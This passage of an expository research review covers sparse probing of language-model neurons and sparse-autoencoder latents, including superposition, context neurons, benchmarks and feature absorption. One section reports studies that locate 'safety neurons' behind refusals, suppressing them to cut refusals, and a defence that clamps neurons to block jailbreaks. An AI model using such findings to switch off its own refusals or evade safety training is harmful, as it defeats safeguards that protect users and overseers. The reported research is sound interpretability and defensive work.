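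Newer work has mostly refined simple scores. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) still ranks latents by absolute mean difference, but first divides each latent by its average activation when it is active. In the earlier example, two units had equal Δ, but one was rarely but strongly active on French text and the other was weakly but always active. After the division, the first unit scores 0.01 and the second scores 1.

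*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) mainly selects the latents with the highest individual F1 scores, and compares this method with brute-force search, forward selection and sparse logistic regression. Ranking by individual F1 came close to the best F1 that brute force could reach, but needed more latents. On realistic data, this ranking needed the fewest latents with ReLU autoencoders, while sparse logistic regression needed the fewest with autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active per input.

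Training of the final probe has also become more careful. Gurnee and colleagues tuned their settings on a few model-concept pairs and reused them for the rest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* instead tries 11 penalty strengths, picks the one with the best AUROC on a held-out fifth of the training data, and then refits the probe on all the training data. It also splits each gated neuron into a positive and a negative part, so a neuron whose positive and negative activations mean different things counts as two candidates.

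## What sparse probes have found in language models

In case studies published in 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes mainly to find neurons to study more closely. They then recorded those neurons' activations on far more text than the probes had used. They also ablated some of the neurons, fixing their activations at zero, and measured how the model's predictions changed. Later work has confirmed some of their findings and complicated others.

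### Compound words

A model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such compound words. For each, they collected 2,000 short sequences ending in the compound, 4,000 in which a different word followed the first word, and 4,000 in which a different word came before the second.

Many single neurons separated the compound from the other sequences almost perfectly. But on wider text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The probing data could not reveal this because every negative example shared a word with the compound. A neuron's strongest activations can also be misleading. One neuron in the 70M model responds to "prime factors" among many other phrases, but in 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning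 with "Schönhe".

Summing the activations of several of these neurons works much better than using one alone. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

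In an idealised version, each phrase activates exactly three neurons at strength 1, and no two phrases share more than one neuron. The activations of a phrase's three neurons then sum to 3 when that phrase occurs and to at most 1 when any other phrase does. A layer of 8,192 neurons could hold about 11 million phrases, with each neuron responding to about 4,000 of them. The scheme works because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. If several could be present together, their activations would add up and produce false positives.

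The weights of the early layers are a further hint of superposition. Suppose a network stores n mutually exclusive concepts as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius α. It reads each one back as ReLU(α² cos θ + b), where θ is the angle between the stored point and the concept's own point. The result should be 1 at θ = 0 and 0 at the neighbouring points, so

α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = 1 − α²

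Representing five concepts requires α² = 1.4 and b = −0.4, while representing 100 requires α² = 507 and b = −506. Crowding more concepts together therefore requires large weights and very negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers, though they note that something other than superposition could cause it.

Later work supports that warning. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with its best match in each of the other models was, on average, at least 0.5 higher than its correlation with its best match among randomly mixed neurons. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met this criterion. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and they were mostly off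 but occasionally very active, as one would expect of monosemantic neurons. Yet they too had larger weights and more negative biases than most neurons in their layer. A neuron that should stay off until one rare concept appears also needs a negative bias, so the weights alone can't distinguish a crowded neuron from a specialised one.

### Are neurons better than random directions?

The compound words may be stored along directions unrelated to individual neurons. Each neuron would then respond slightly to many phrases, and a probe could still find a few neurons that work. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations by a random square matrix, making each new coordinate a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. They trained a 1-sparse probe on each of the 100 neurons and 100 mixtures with the largest mean differences, then compared the best 50 from each group. They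 repeated this with five random matrices.

In the early layers of the 1B model, single neurons predicted compound words better than single mixtures did. Probes on several neurons also generally had a lower loss than probes on the same number of mixtures. There were as many candidate mixtures as candidate neurons, so the neurons' advantage can't come from having more candidates to choose from. Usually one to five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 still had high F1 scores.

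This is good evidence that the neuron basis is meaningful. It doesn't show that neurons are the best directions available, since random mixtures are a weak baseline. It also doesn't establish superposition, which also requires the model to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues support that requirement with a plausibility argument: GPT-3 can probably recognise more people by name than it has neurons (roughly 5 million), and it has to compute something to recognise them because names usually span several tokens.

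### Context neurons

Some concepts describe a whole passage, such as "this is French" or "this is Python code". Gurnee and colleagues expected these concepts to have dedicated neurons because they affect the prediction of almost every token, so interference would make many predictions worse, and because they are less mutually exclusive than phrases. The probes found neurons for natural languages, programming languages and types of document.

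Token-by-token activations showed that the French neuron doesn't respond only to nouns. In the 1B model, one neuron is active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use the word. The activations suggested that later layers could use signals like this to predict what follows. Another neuron, in the 6.9B model, responds to documents from the US patent office.

Ablating a context neuron made the model worse at predicting text of the matching kind but barely affected its predictions on other text. In the 70M model, ablating the French neuron raised the loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) by 8% on French text. In the 6.9B model, ablating one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The context neurons shown for that model track document types such as patents, so the two figures may be for different concepts. The larger model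 also has 43 times as many neurons, so each one probably matters less.

Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless decline to call these neurons provably monosemantic. A proof would need a search through billions of tokens, using a definition of French that settles borderline cases. For example, the French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many code neurons do not fire on code comments. Responses to rare concepts are even harder to detect. If a neuron also responded to something that occurs once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 300 million would contain about three examples, too few to show up in an average.

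*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) follows a German neuron in the 70M model through training. A threshold on this neuron's activation distinguished German from English text with an F1 of 0.97 on 4,000 held-out activations, half from each language. Fixing the neuron at its average for English text raised the loss on German by over 10%. Part of this effect was direct, since the neuron raises the probability of common German tokens. The rest came through neurons in later layers that complete common German phrases only when the German neuron is active.

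The same study shows that a neuron can be a good detector without noticeably affecting the model's loss. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons, almost 2% of the model's total, that separated German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. (Always answering "German" would give 0.67.) Many soon lost this ability, and ablating most of the 229 had no noticeable effect on the loss at any stage. Even the main German neuron, whose F1 reached 0.9 by the 13th checkpoint, raised the loss by only 0.4% when ablated at the 20th, compared with over 10% by the 100th.

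### What changes in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, judging by the F1 score of the best layer. The trend was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with model size, and for some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest.

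They suggest two opposing causes. The first is the quantization hypothesis, which says that models learn concepts roughly in order of how much each one improves predictions. Even a small model would then learn parts of speech, but only a model with enough capacity would give an occupation its own neuron. The second is neuron splitting, in which a larger model replaces one broad neuron with several narrow ones.

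Splitting makes a representation look less sparse even though it has become more precise. For example, a small model might have one neuron for the concept "written in capitals", with an F1 of 1. A larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. If each covers a third of the cases and never fires elsewhere, the best single neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, which gives an F1 of only 0.5. A probe needs all three neurons to get back to 1. A flat curve for a concept could therefore mean that nothing changed, or that the two causes cancelled out.

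Larger models also have more neurons and layers to choose from, which by itself tends to raise the best score. All seven models come from one family and were trained on the same data, so the trends might differ in other models.

### Superposition, unions and combinations

When a handful of neurons together predict a concept well but a single neuron predicts it poorly, the concept may be in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out two other explanations. The neurons might represent narrower concepts that together make up the probed concept, or broader concepts that overlap in it.

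Their example of a union is "athlete". They found separate neurons for particular kinds of athlete, such as baseball players, and a probe for "athlete" can add these up. A model might also represent an overlap, such as "living female footballer", with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. If half the people in the data are alive, half are women, a fifth are footballers, and these properties are independent, then the football neuron alone has a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. All three neurons together have an F1 of 1, because only living female footballers activate all of them.

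| Explanation | Active when the concept is present | Also active on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superposition | Several of the neurons | Unrelated things |
| Union of narrower concepts | Usually one of the neurons | Little else |
| Overlap of broader concepts | All of the neurons | Other cases of the broader concepts |

Checking which neurons fire together can identify a union, as with the athletes, where only one of the neurons fired for any given name. This check can't separate superposition from an overlap, because several neurons fire together in both cases. Only the test in the last column can, and it requires data from outside the probing set. That test also changed the athlete result. Averaged over every token in the vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to anything about their sport, including its players' names, while the "ice hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

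### Using precision and recall

When a neuron fits a concept imperfectly, its precision and recall suggest where to look next. A probe for passive verbs found a neuron in the 6.9B model with high recall and low precision. The neuron fired on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that modify a noun, as in "the letter written yesterday". A probe for verbs found a neuron with high precision and low recall, which fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and there is no reason why a network's categories should.

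The compound-word neurons, which are polysemantic, also all had higher recall than precision.

Both measures depend on the negative examples. One neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Nearly all the rest were section titles. For example, suppose paper titles make up 0.1% of all tokens and section titles 0.15%, and a neuron fires only on these. In running text, its precision for paper titles is 40%. But in a probing set with 26% paper-title tokens and randomly chosen negatives, its precision is 99.6% because few of the negatives are section titles.

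Researchers can check what a neuron does without labels by multiplying its output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores. The result shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. As expected, the neurons made most capitalised tokens more likely and most lower-case ones less likely. The exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help with web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence.

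### Concepts without a few good neurons

Gurnee and colleagues had hoped to find a "falsehood" neuron, but sparse probes did poorly on a data set of true and false statements. Accuracy kept rising with k until it reached 90% in the best layer at about k = 1,024. They think even this probe detects something like surprise at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself. Accuracy may have stopped rising there only because their filter had kept just 1,024 neurons per layer. Common prefixes and suffixes had no good sparse probe either, perhaps because the token's own embedding already contains that information.

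Sparse probes also found neurons in the 6.9B model that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. Gurnee and colleagues ablated such neurons one at a time while the model answered questions about these facts, and little changed. The model may have computed the fact in an earlier layer, so that the neuron only responds to it, or other neurons may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

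Redundancy can vary even between closely related concepts. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, chose small sets of autoencoder latents that indicated how two words are related. Zeroing these latents easily disrupted the signal for pairs like "dog, beagle", where the second word is more specific, but hardly weakened it for pairs like "dog, animal". They measured the effect on a probe's output, so the result doesn't show how zeroing the latents would change what the model writes.

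### Choosing neurons by their effect

Probes find neurons that carry information, but other methods search directly for neurons that influence the output, and these have found small groups with large effects. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with one true and one false answer, labelled A and B. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each unit, including parts of the attention layers, contributed to the probability of the right letter. This method adds up a unit's influence on the output as its activation moves from a baseline to its actual value. They selected units on half of the TruthfulQA questions, which are designed to attract common misconceptions, and ran the statistical tests on the other half. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after setting the selected units to zero.

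| Model | Units | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 55.2 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0 | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
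| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4 | 59.1 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

Zeroing equally many random units changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by less than one point. This rules out that zeroing any 37 units would have the same effect, but it doesn't show that the selected units encode truth. In OLMo 2 7B, zeroing the selected units barely lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, where it was already close to guessing (50%). On MMLU, a general knowledge exam with four options per question, accuracy fell nearly to guessing (25%). Damage to the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions would explain that better than damage to a representation of truth. So *Truth Neurons* doesn't contradict the failed search for a falsehood neuron, which tested whether a few neurons reveal that a statement is false.

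Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like…", and ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. When all but about 200 neurons were fixed at their average activations, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct form on held-out sentences, and when only those 200 were fixed, it lost nearly all of it. They also tested a single neuron on 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Changing that neuron's activation made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital in most cases.

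A large effect from ablation may not be specific to the ability being tested. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), ablating 14,304 neurons that were not tied to any one programming language, about 1% of the total, reduced success at writing code from 35–49% to zero in all five languages tested. But a model that could no longer produce any coherent text would also score zero. Showing that the ablation specifically damaged coding requires other tasks that it leaves intact, as Gurnee and colleagues had for their context neurons.

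### Skill neurons

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, combined prediction with intervention a year before the Pythia case studies. They studied RoBERTa, a transformer that fills in missing words, on seven tasks such as judging sentiment or sorting news by topic. They first adapted it to each task by prompt tuning, which adds a few trainable vectors before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For tasks with two classes, they then used each neuron as a classifier that predicts one class when its activation on one of these vectors is above its average there, and the other class when it is below. They also counted neurons that were reliably wrong, since reversing their predictions makes them accurate.

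On most tasks, one neuron or a few did about as well as the whole tuned model, for example 91.6% accuracy against 91.8%. The largest gap was 56.0% against 70.0%. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to neurons' activations, accuracy fell much more if they disturbed the most predictive neurons than if they disturbed random ones. For sentiment in tweets, neurons selected on film reviews also mattered more than neurons from unrelated tasks, so these neurons encode more than the details of one data set.

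The skills seem to come largely from the original training rather than from prompt tuning, which could create skill neurons by writing the answer into the positions that the method reads. With random, untrained prompts, the best neurons still did much better than guessing. Disturbing the original skill neurons also hurt the performance of RoBERTa versions adapted by other methods that leave the neurons' weights unchanged.

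### Safety neurons

Several groups have looked for neurons behind a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training. Their training method could only rescale neurons' activations, so each neuron kept its meaning. They ranked neurons by the root-mean-square difference between the two versions' activations while the model generated its answers. Then they ran the earlier version and, at each token, replaced the top-ranked neurons' activations with those of the safety-trained version.

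Replacing about 20,000 neurons in the earlier version, 3–6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety gain. The result also held for other collections of harmful requests. Replacing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method selects the neurons that the training changed most, and replacing neurons that hardly changed can't do much. A stricter control would compare sets of neurons with the same total change. The selected set is also sparse only relative to the whole model, since 20,000 neurons are too many to interpret one by one.

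Newer studies arrive at smaller sets by adding a causal test to the probe. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that accept both text and images. They labelled requests by whether the model refused, not by whether the request was harmful, so that the probe wouldn't simply learn to recognise dangerous topics. The probe narrowed about a million units to around 2,000 candidates per model. The team then replaced each candidate's activation with its average for safe requests, and kept the candidates for which this reduced refusals significantly more than it did for 300 control neurons. Because some units take over only after others are silenced, the team repeated the search up to three times.

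Between 48 and 130 units per model passed the causal test, and suppressing them together reduced refusals of written requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. For harmful images, the same procedure found at most nine units, with no consistent effect. The drop from 2,000 candidates to about 100 shows that a probe can select many more units than a causal test confirms. It isn't quite the probe's failure rate, because the causal test had a fixed budget and started with the top-ranked candidates.

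Lists of neurons selected with probes are fairly repeatable. In *NeST* (2026), the sets of safety neurons from probes trained with different random seeds had an average Jaccard similarity of 76.8%. (This is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of equal size would share about 87% of their members.) When the harmful requests came from a different source, the overlap was still more than 90% for most models. Repeatability shows that a selection isn't an accident of one run, but neurons that merely correlate with refusal can be selected just as consistently.

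Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, used neuron selection to defend models against attacks designed to get around their safety training. They tested every neuron for a difference in activation between 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, correcting for the number of tests, and excluded neurons that were also strongly active on ordinary exam questions. They ranked the rest by AUROC and held the top 2,500 (5,000 in the largest model) at their average activation for harmful prompts, which made the models refuse. The attacks then succeeded at most 2.0% of the time on average, while scores for general usefulness fell by 0.5–5.3%.

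The difference between harmful and harmless prompts was statistically significant for almost every neuron, even after the correction, so the test ruled out few of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore had to decide how many neurons to keep.

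## Sparse probes on the latents of sparse autoencoders

If a model spreads a concept over many polysemantic neurons, no small set of neurons will detect it cleanly. One response is to select among the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead. The autoencoder trains without labels, so if one latent matches a concept well, the labels were used only to select it.

### From text to a probe

The usual pipeline has five steps.

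1. Choose a layer and an autoencoder trained on it. Autoencoders differ in width, which is the number of latents, and in L0, the average number of latents active on a token.
2. Run the labelled texts through the model and encode the activations. Keep the latents at the last token, or take each latent's average or maximum over the text.
3. On the selection set, rank the latents by absolute mean difference and keep the top k.
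4. Fit a logistic regression on those k latents, choosing the strength of its penalty by cross-validation.
5. Measure the result on the test set.

The right k depends on the purpose. Researchers set k to 1 when they want to know whether a concept has its own latent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 16 latents for probes that a person could read and 128 for performance. In their tests, probes generally improved with a larger k and a higher L0, while the autoencoder's width mattered little.

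### Do latents make better probes?

Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing as a practical task on which to test whether latents help. Latents should have an advantage when training data are poor, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful variables is less likely to fit noise.

The study used 113 data sets with yes/no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. The competing probes on the raw activations were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, each with ten settings to choose from.

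Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latent probes help a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and only then looks at the test set. They compared the practitioner's test AUROC with and without latent probes among the options, a method they call the "quiver of arrows". This avoids the unfair advantage latents would have gained from training many latent probes and reporting whichever did best on the test set. The method fails when the validation data don't resemble the test data, so for noisy labels and shifted texts they compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression.

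| Condition | What they varied | Result for latent probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Chosen for 14 of 113 data sets; average AUROC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
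| Distribution shift | Altered test texts for 8 data sets | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the harder conditions, the practitioner chose latent probes for up to 40 data sets because they scored best on validation data, but this didn't improve results on test data. We'd expect that from adding more candidates of about the same quality.

A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts, but only 0.64 in one of the shifted data sets, where the texts were in French. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. It had looked like a detector for living rooms because the selection set contained only English texts.

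Latents also helped the researchers find problems in two data sets, but so did ordinary logistic regression once they looked at what it responded to most strongly. In a set of human and ChatGPT texts, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and a latent that fired mainly on punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. On CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent's predictions conflicted with labels that turned out to be doubtful. A majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. On the sentences with wrong labels, this single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

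### How the baselines changed the verdict

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who led the study, had reported results more favorable to latent probes in an earlier blog post covering over 60 data sets. The probes beat the best baseline in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. With very noisy labels, they beat logistic regression on more than 60% of data sets. Kantamneni and Engels later added a note to the post calling their new results "substantially more negative".

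The post counted how often the latent probes won, but when data was scarce they also lost by their largest margins. A method that sometimes wins is useful only if one can tell in advance when it will, which is what the quiver of arrows tests. The post also used test data to choose what it compared. It picked the best baseline by test results, which favored the baselines, and the widest autoencoder because it won most often on test data, which favored the latent probes.

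A second reversal came from how the probes combined tokens. Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for latents on one data set, using each latent's maximum over the whole text. Its baseline used the maximum of each residual stream coordinate in the same way. But the residual stream has no privileged basis, so the separate maxima of its coordinates may not mean much.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with 128 latents on 60 data sets. Latent probes that read only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of data sets. Taking maxima over the text raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still saw only the last token. The researchers then gave the baselines a probe that can read the whole text:

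s = Σₜ αₜ (v · hₜ), where αₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q · hᵤ)

Here hₜ is the activation vector at token t. Training learns a vector q, which determines each token's weight, and a vector v, which is used to detect the concept from the token's activation. With this probe among the baselines, the latents' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so most of their apparent advantage had come from using more tokens.

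Kantamneni and colleagues don't treat the result as a case against sparse autoencoders in general, noting that even a model's true internal variables might help a probe only a little. They also discuss a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which latent probes outperformed baselines on safety-related data, though these baselines again read only a single token. A team at Google DeepMind had meanwhile found latents inferior on its own safety-related probing task, and moved away from research on sparse autoencoders.

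The most direct reply is Peng, Movva and colleagues' position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). They accept that latents may be poor tools for acting on a concept the researcher can already name and label. But they argue that latents are useful because a dictionary lists concepts nobody thought to label, which a supervised probe can't do. The negative results are consistent with this argument, since all 113 data sets came with labels. Proponents still have to confirm the discovered concepts on new data.

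### Using latents to generate hypotheses

HypotheSAEs, introduced by Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, is the clearest example of such a discovery tool. It takes texts paired with an outcome, such as headlines and their click rates, and searches for properties of the text that predict the outcome.

One method trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings from a separate model. It then fits an L1-penalised regression from the latents to an outcome, adjusting the penalty λ by binary search until exactly the desired number of latents remains. For each remaining latent, a language model reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and proposes a description of the difference. It does this several times. A second language model applies each description to 200 more texts, and the description that best matches the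 latent's activity becomes the hypothesis.

A theorem connects the latent to its description. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, ignoring its sign, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / m

where precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent, and m is the share of texts without the described property or the share on which the latent is silent, whichever is smaller. The bound is loose at realistic effect sizes. If S(latent) is 0.16, m is 0.95, and precision and recall are both 0.8, the right side is 0.21, so the description could still have no relationship with the outcome at all.

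The evidence therefore comes from the final test. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark which held-out texts fit each description, then put all 20 descriptions for a data set into one regression. They counted a description as significant if its p-value was below 0.05/20. Correcting for 20 tests, rather than for the thousands of latents searched, is legitimate because the held-out texts played no part in choosing the 20 descriptions.

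Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. On two of the data sets, two of these other methods used only a subset of the training texts to limit their cost. All methods used the full set for headlines, where the gap was widest, with 15 significant hypotheses against 5, 3 and 1. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, while those containing a question to the reader got fewer. These effects were small. No significant headline hypothesis had an AUROC above 0.58 by itself, and all 20 together reached 0.69.

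Later work adds safeguards. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) includes known variables, such as a text's date, in the selection step, so that a latent has to add predictive information beyond them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that generating hypotheses on this scale also requires statistical tests designed for it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the approach to find cues of AI-written text and reports that they make strong classifiers. Such cues may still be specific to the collection they were found in. A held-out test drawn from the same collection would have confirmed the full stops in the ChatGPT data as a cue.

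The latents here describe a set of texts. HypotheSAEs doesn't examine whether any language model uses them.

### Sparse probing as a score for autoencoders

Researchers also use sparse probing to evaluate autoencoders on known concepts. If an autoencoder has separated the concepts properly, a probe on one latent should do well. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes this as one of eight measures in a standard test suite and applies it to over 200 autoencoders.

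Karvonen and colleagues' version has 35 yes/no tasks from five collections, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. They average each latent's activations over the tokens of a text, select the k latents whose mean activations differ most between the two classes, and train a logistic regression on them. The score is the regression's accuracy, computed for k = 1, 2 and 5. They concentrate on k = 1.

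Every autoencoder clearly beat a probe on individual coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Those coordinates are a weak baseline because the residual stream has no privileged basis. MLP neurons would have been a harder and more informative one. The autoencoders' scores fell in a narrow range that hardly separated designs, widths or levels of sparsity.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much of that range is noise by scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. At k = 1 the standard deviation was 0.009, so two autoencoders scored once each must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. A newer variant of the score uses the 113 data sets of Kantamneni and colleagues and a cross-validated L1 penalty, which lowers the threshold to 0.004.

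He also tested the score on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, which let him check how closely an autoencoder's latents matched those directions. For tasks about a single direction, the rank correlation between the score and the quality of the match was 0.70 at k = 1 and 0.76 at k = 4. At k = 16 the score was no longer informative, because accuracy was over 99% for almost every autoencoder even though the average cosine similarity between latents and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

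So the score is informative but imprecise. When Chanin trained four similar variants of one design from three seeds each, the original score at k = 1 ranked a different variant first for each seed. He also cites work in which autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on sparse probing, which is a more basic concern than noise.

### Absorption

A 1-sparse probe can also fail because the latent it reads doesn't fire on some of the cases it should. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B that detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but a separate latent for that word and its spelling variants does. They call this feature absorption, where a narrower latent takes over some of the cases that belong to a broader one.

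The sparsity penalty causes the latent for "starts with S" to stay off on the word "short". Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction p and "short" by a perpendicular direction c, both of length 1, so that the activation on "short" is p + c. Suppose also that the columns of the autoencoder's decoder D have length 1. With one latent for p and one for c, both have to be active at strength 1, and the penalty, which is λ times the sum of the strengths, is 2λ. If the "short" latent instead has the column (p + c)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength √2, and the penalty drops to about 1.41λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the second, in which the S latent is off.

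Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four true directions. The parent direction was present in 25% of samples and its child in 5%, always with the parent. The autoencoder learned a parent latent that fired only when the child was absent. This latent has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.8, for an F1 of 0.89. When the four directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them.

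Adding a second latent to the probe would fix it in the toy model, but in a language model, many word-specific latents may each absorb a small share of the cases. If "short" made up 0.5% of words starting with S, and its latent fired five times as strongly as the main one, that latent's mean difference would still be only 0.025 times the main latent's typical activation. A ranking by mean difference would therefore place it very low.

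This makes absorption harder to detect than ordinary splitting, in which a concept divides into a few large parts. One autoencoder had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a small l, and raising k from 1 to 2 clearly increased the probe's F1. Chanin and colleagues count an increase of more than 0.03 as a split. To find absorption, they looked for words on which none of the split latents activated but a dense probe still gave the correct answer, then used ablation to check whether one other latent carried the information. For "short", the word-specific latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, the effect disappeared.

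They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several other latents jointly represent its feature. Karvonen and colleagues' version of the measure includes both cases. By that measure, absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow latents at once in nested dictionaries.

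A latent with a clear description can therefore have exceptions that are not apparent from its description or its strongest activations. These exceptions matter most where missing a case would be harmful, as in a monitor for deception.

### Were the neurons good enough?

The argument for using latents rests on the assumption that individual neurons mix too many concepts to be useful units of analysis. Arora and colleagues tested part of this assumption by comparing how many neurons and how many latents a circuit needs to preserve the model's choice of verb form.

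Earlier comparisons had used coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs to represent "neurons". Circuits made of neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller, which removed most of the latents' advantage. The rest disappeared when Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with a better estimate of each unit's effect, which treats the network's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass. Neurons then gave circuits as small as those from latents of the same layers. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, whereas circuits of latents may need an extra component for the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

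This is good evidence that researchers should try neurons before they train an autoencoder. It doesn't show that the neurons are monosemantic, since a small set of polysemantic neurons can also drive a behaviour. The main comparison covered four simple sentence patterns, and circuits for more complex questions are still large. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions.

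All comparisons of this kind are limited because the right answer is unknown. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore built a small language model whose neurons can serve as the right answer. They trained the five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations per token, which pushes neurons to specialise. Given descriptions of these neurons, a language model predicted when they fire with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7% for neurons in an ordinary model of the same width.

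The layer's output is then a sum of eight known vectors, and an autoencoder trained on that output should recover them. Korznikov and colleagues gave it the correct number of latents and of active latents. They measured the cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest latent, which averaged 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse code, reached 0.709.

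Even these figures are partly due to chance, because each is the best match among 8,192 candidates. In 256 dimensions, the closest of 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24. The autoencoder did better than that but was far from recovering the neurons, even though conditions were more favourable than in any real model. The result held for other numbers of active latents and two other autoencoder designs. It may not carry over to large models, whose MLP layers don't have this enforced sparsity.

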